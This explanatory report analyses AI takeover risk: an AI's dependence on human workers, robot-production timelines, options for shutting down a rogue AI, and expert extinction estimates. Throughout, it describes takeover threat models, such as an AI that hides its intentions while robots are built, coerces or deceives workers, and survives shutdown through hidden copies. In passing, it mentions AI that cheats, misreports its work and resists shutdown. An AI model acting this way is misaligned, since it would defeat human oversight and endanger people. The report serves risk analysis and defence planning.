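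The analysis is a framework and doesn't measure anything. It gives no probability of extinction. It also doesn't score how likely or how detectable each failure is, though engineering analyses of this kind normally do. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, but neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap's size. Even a growing gap needn't be dangerous if the safeguards started with plenty of margin.

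### What an AI would still need from people

Today's AI depends on people for electricity, repairs, new chips and the transport that brings fuel and parts. Some of these needs are much more urgent than others. If the grid fails, a data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two, after which people have to deliver more or restore the grid.

Repairs can wait a little longer. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 chips training its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them with little human help, but it couldn't replace broken parts.

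New chips are the least urgent need. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. An AI with electricity and a repair crew could therefore survive for years without a chip industry. Growing would be very hard, though, because the most advanced chips require machines that only one Dutch company builds, factories that are mostly in Taiwan, and suppliers in many other countries.

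An AI that killed most people before it could do this work itself would probably cause its own shutdown. RAND's team reached the same conclusion about its disease scenario. The Sociable reports that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

This makes an early extermination unlikely to succeed, but an early takeover could leave workers in their jobs. Dutch railway staff kept trains running under German occupation until September 1944, when the government in exile called a strike. The Germans then brought in their own railway workers to run the trains they needed most. An AI without robots would have no replacements, so it would have to pay its workers, frighten them or hide from them whom they worked for.

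### How soon robots could do the work

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how quickly robots could end this dependence. They wrote the paper, which they call a rough research note, for Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a trained AI at once, but building millions of robots would take years.

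At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would tell them how, for example through phones that let it watch and advise each worker. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. An AI directing so much of the workforce would have great influence over the physical economy, but workers could still refuse its instructions.

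Eventually, robots could do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would then take to double. The first method starts from American factories, which each year add value worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If these factories made only more factories and machines, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, so the first doubling would take a year or less.

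The second method compares what a humanoid robot costs, about $100,000, with what it could earn. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and twice as productively as the average labourer would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would make the robots more expensive, while replacing human office work with AI would make them cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year.

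They are less certain than this agreement suggests, since one of their appendices concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years when demand was high.

Growth would probably speed up as manufacturers gained experience. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when they wrote. Ten doublings would turn 100,000 into about 100 million, and if each did the work of six people, as in the second method, they could replace 600 million workers. The time this would take depends heavily on the assumptions:

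| Doubling time halves | If the first doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| After every doubling | 2 years | 6 years |
| After every third doubling | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| After every fifth doubling | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Never | 10 years | 30 years |

These periods begin only once robots can do all the physical work that people do, which they can't yet. Converting existing factories could speed up the early doublings, but a single type of hard-to-expand equipment could slow the growth of everything else, and chip factories are an obvious candidate. Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials wouldn't be a serious limit, because economies have found substitutes in the past, but they say this needs more research. Their learning curves become useless if extended far enough. After a billionfold increase in robots, the curves give doubling times anywhere from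 a few days to less than a second.

The final limit on Earth would probably be energy. Davidson and Hadshar note that the planet would become uninhabitable if people or machines produced much more energy than it receives from the sun. An AI that controlled an economy producing that much energy could therefore cause extinction without aiming to, though Vermeer's team considered unintended extinction implausible in the three cases it studied.

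An AI could survive without people with fewer than 100 million robots, as long as it had enough to run some power plants, data centres and workshops, and a large stock of spare parts. It might be able to build the robots openly, because companies want cheap labour and governments want military strength. It would then only have to hide its intentions. The need for robots probably gives people some years to discover a misaligned AI, but they may spend those years building the robots it needs.

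### Switching off data centres

While an AI still depends on human workers, the most direct way to stop it is to cut the power to its computers. Today's hardware makes this easier, because the most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, most of which are in big buildings with known owners and heavy power connections. Governments could also track chips after they leave the factory, much as they monitor materials for nuclear weapons.

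*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, calls on the US government to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. It considers several ways AI development could go and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, which it calls "Off Switch and Halt". An off-switch in one country would do little to stop a copy running in another, so international agreements matter as much as the off-switch itself.

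RAND's second study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), doesn't assess this option. It considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. But Vermeer suggests that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than the drastic measures he examines.

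### Stopping an AI that has spread

Those drastic measures are an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and the use of other AI. A nuclear explosion in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover its mainland with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The AI might survive, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably and a windowless building with metal walls reduces it tenfold. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid than to the AI, and people would need the grid to fight what remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

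Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies, but it would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and much else. The US government could try to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, but it would need control of nearly all of them at once, including many abroad. It could also try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organisations at the top of that system are American. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

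Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through on private cables and satellites. Vermeer thinks it probably isn't feasible without rebuilding parts of the internet for the purpose. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached, and organise this without the internet.

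Using other AI against a rogue AI could do less damage to the things people rely on. Vermeer describes one kind of program that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another that would find the rogue AI and delete it. The second would have an important advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But it would have to be capable enough to win and stay under human control, and Vermeer isn't sure it could do both. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

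Vermeer therefore stresses prevention and planning before a crisis. But his pessimism applies to an extreme case, in which an AI is spreading or likely to spread worldwide and can survive without human maintainers. People would have a much better chance against an AI that still needed them to keep the electricity on.

A different approach is to strengthen infrastructure in advance so that an attack does less harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic view that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The post points out that such safeguards would also help against people who used AI to seize power. Safeguards that worked would be extremely valuable, but nobody can test them against a superintelligence before one exists.

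### Whether people would act in time

Paul Christiano argues that shutting down an AI is harder than it sounds because the economy may depend on it, copies may be running elsewhere, people may be confused about what is happening, and some may take the AI's side.

Economic dependence on AI matters because officials would have to decide on a shutdown before they were certain it was needed. The world economy produces roughly $2 trillion of goods and services a week. A week's shutdown would cost about $20 billion if it stopped 1 per cent of this output. If it stopped 30 per cent, it would cost about $600 billion, and people would die in hospitals and on roads that had come to depend on AI. An official who thought there was a one in ten chance of a takeover might accept the smaller cost but hesitate over the larger one. Companies could reduce the cost by keeping simpler backup systems ready, but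 they would pay for those systems every year without using them.

Small copies of the AI running elsewhere matter less, and large ones are hard to hide from the owners of the chips they run on. This helps people as long as those owners want to stop the AI. If a foreign government had a copy and trusted it, or hoped to use it against a rival, the copy's size and electricity use would not help anyone else shut it down.

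In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, players acted as senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Confusion about who was responsible was a problem, because the players needed to know this to decide how to respond. They also wanted a response plan made before the crisis. Defenders can sometimes act without knowing who is responsible, though. In the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company locked out the agents a week before OpenAI discovered that they were its own. But switching off a country's data centres is a bigger decision than blocking an attack, and a government would want to know whose AI it was fighting before doing so.

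Human allies of the AI could make any of these problems worse by hiding a copy of it or delaying a decision in court. They needn't be a majority, since one well-equipped data centre might be enough to keep the AI running. People who want to stop it don't need everyone's agreement either, as long as they control the power supply.

A shutdown is least disruptive and most likely to work early, while the AI depends on a few data centres and the economy can do without it. But the only evidence of danger at that stage may be some suspicious test results or a break-in that did little harm. A government could decide in advance what evidence would justify cutting the power, who could give the order, and which services would need a replacement for the AI within the first hour.

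## Expert surveys, forecasts and warnings

Officials who must decide on a shutdown before the evidence is complete will probably ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Some of the largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that has run four since 2016. It published the latest in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

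### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023 to take a survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was 18 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

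The question sets no deadline and doesn't require AI to escape human control, so it could also cover a dictator using obedient AI to rule everyone else for ever. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents specifically about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question that year, even though the general question includes that catastrophe among others. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

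AI Impacts also asks about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents thought this argument likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely. Those answers predate modern language models. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions the same.

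Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer and much smaller survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 26 per cent said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that such AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A "major risk" could also mean many things short of extinction.

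### How the question and the sample change the answer

AI Impacts surveyed researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

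The low response rate leaves even more room for error. About half of those who answered the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Among everyone invited, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if none of the people who didn't respond would have given such an answer, to about 95 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Researchers can compare response rates by career stage or country, but this can't show whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply.

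Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. These researchers know the newest models best, but they may have joined because they already believed AI would soon be very powerful.

Researchers who give extinction a 10 per cent chance may still worry more about other risks. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 27 per cent of the experts, while 22 per cent picked dangerous capabilities. Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

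### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about several kinds of catastrophe. They worked alone at first, then debated in teams and could revise their forecasts.

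In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a takeover that spared most people would not have counted. How participants were selected may explain some of the disagreement. About four in ten of the experts were active in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters.

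Very small probabilities are also hard to express. In a related FRI survey, members of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now questions a standing panel several times a year. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These dates are later than most AI companies expect, partly because FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation.

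For an earlier round, FRI reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 25 per cent, while seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid". FRI then corrected its wording.

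### The paper of 28 September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a joint argument, so its number of authors can't show how many researchers agree with it. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

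Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could make AI advance faster than society can adapt, weaken human control over it, and let one state or company overpower the rest. They fear that misaligned AI could corrupt the training of its successors or keep running outside its developer's computers. In the extreme case, they think this could lead to human extinction. But they don't claim that an explosion has begun, and they note that today's AI still cheats, misreports its work and fails some research tasks that experienced people can do. They also think AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general.

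Chan and colleagues do not estimate the probability of an explosion or a catastrophe. Their main evidence is an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns ratio, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central values for three branches of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of them extend below 1. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, assuming that AI does all the research and no other bottleneck appears. If we repeat their calculation with Davidson and Houlden's median returns exponent of about 1.05, the same speed-up takes about ten years.

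The paper concludes cautiously that "preliminary evidence suggests" an intelligence explosion is possible, but it argues much more firmly that this is enough reason for governments to prepare and to demand more information from AI companies.

### Personal estimates

In the same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several prominent researchers gave their own probabilities for this. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives those of Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives Hinton's, and NDTV Profit reports a later one from Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorem appeared earlier.

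| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None |
| Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not given | None |
| Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
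| Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | About 33% | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | Not given | None |
| Christiano, September | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year and 3 years | None |
| Christiano, November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | 1 year | Significantly higher at full speed |

The period a forecast covers matters as much as the percentage. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, whereas a 10 per cent chance every year adds up to 65 per cent over ten years. Reports often lose such details. A summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the danger at more than 10 per cent "this decade", which ends in about four years, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade".

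Christiano's two figures are for slightly different events. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could include cases where people still ran most of the world but couldn't remove AI systems that were doing great damage. In November, Patel asked him about a narrower event, AI taking over or disempowering humanity. The narrower event can't be more likely over the same period, so the change of event doesn't explain why the figure rose.

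But Christiano may have changed his mind less than it seems from the numbers. In November he was choosing between 1 and 10 per cent, and 4 per cent is proportionally closer to 10 than to 1, so he could have given the same answer in September. He did become more worried about one part of the argument, a sustained acceleration in AI progress. Infobae reports that he raised its probability from 50 per cent to about two-thirds within two months, and noted that METR had reached a similar conclusion about progress at Anthropic. If his estimate of the risk of losing control rose in proportion, it would go from 4 per cent to about 5.

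He also told Patel that there is roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. A takeover that soon would presumably require superintelligence, so a takeover risk well above 10 per cent implies that he thinks superintelligence, if it arrives, has a more than 30 per cent chance of taking over. People who doubt his conclusion may disagree with him about how soon superintelligence will arrive, what it would do, or both.

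Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees mainly about the technology. He thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2024 he dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival as "complete B.S.". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, shares many of LeCun's doubts about them but signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI.

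None of these people has a method for working out the number. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", Turner called his figure intuitive, and Christiano told his audience that any number was a subjective opinion. The estimates aren't independent either, since these researchers read one another's work, and people who have heard "10 per cent" many times may be repeating it. As an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave to AI Impacts' question, and warns that those answers probably echo published expert polls.

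### Who gains from a warning

AI companies can benefit from claims that their products are almost too powerful to control, because these impress investors and customers. Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes for a group that campaigns on AI risk, accepts this as a reason to doubt predictions from insiders. But a company that says its product might kill everyone also invites regulation, and an employee who resigns over the danger gives up a well-paid job. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, but he gave no probability. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang also hadn't said Meta would slow down.

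Campaigners have incentives as well. Gizmodo, as reported by Infobae, noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, but thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Palisade Research, which tested whether models resist shutdown, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

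Sceptics can also have something to gain. Investors in AI lose money if governments halt development, and LeCun now runs a company building an alternative to language models. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either side.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025. In spring 2026, FRI's panel predicted the length of task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. An early version of Claude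 Mythos Preview nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the date researchers forecast for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. If researchers had been taking all the evidence into account, we would expect the date to have moved later in some rounds.

But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In a survey about 2025, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Some famous predictions overestimated AI progress. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, yet hospitals still employ radiologists. Elon Musk forecast that AI would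 be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

If forecasters underestimated AI's maths scores, that is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of how soon AI will become very capable, but a much weaker reason to think they underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. That chance also depends on AI's goals, whether AI could defeat humanity and how people respond. When FRI reviewed its 2022 tournament three years later, it found no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much long-term risk they had predicted.

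Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are almost impossible to score while no catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 4 per cent chance each year and another gives it 10 per cent. A year without a takeover favours the first forecaster by only 96 to 90, and ten such years would do so by only about two to one.
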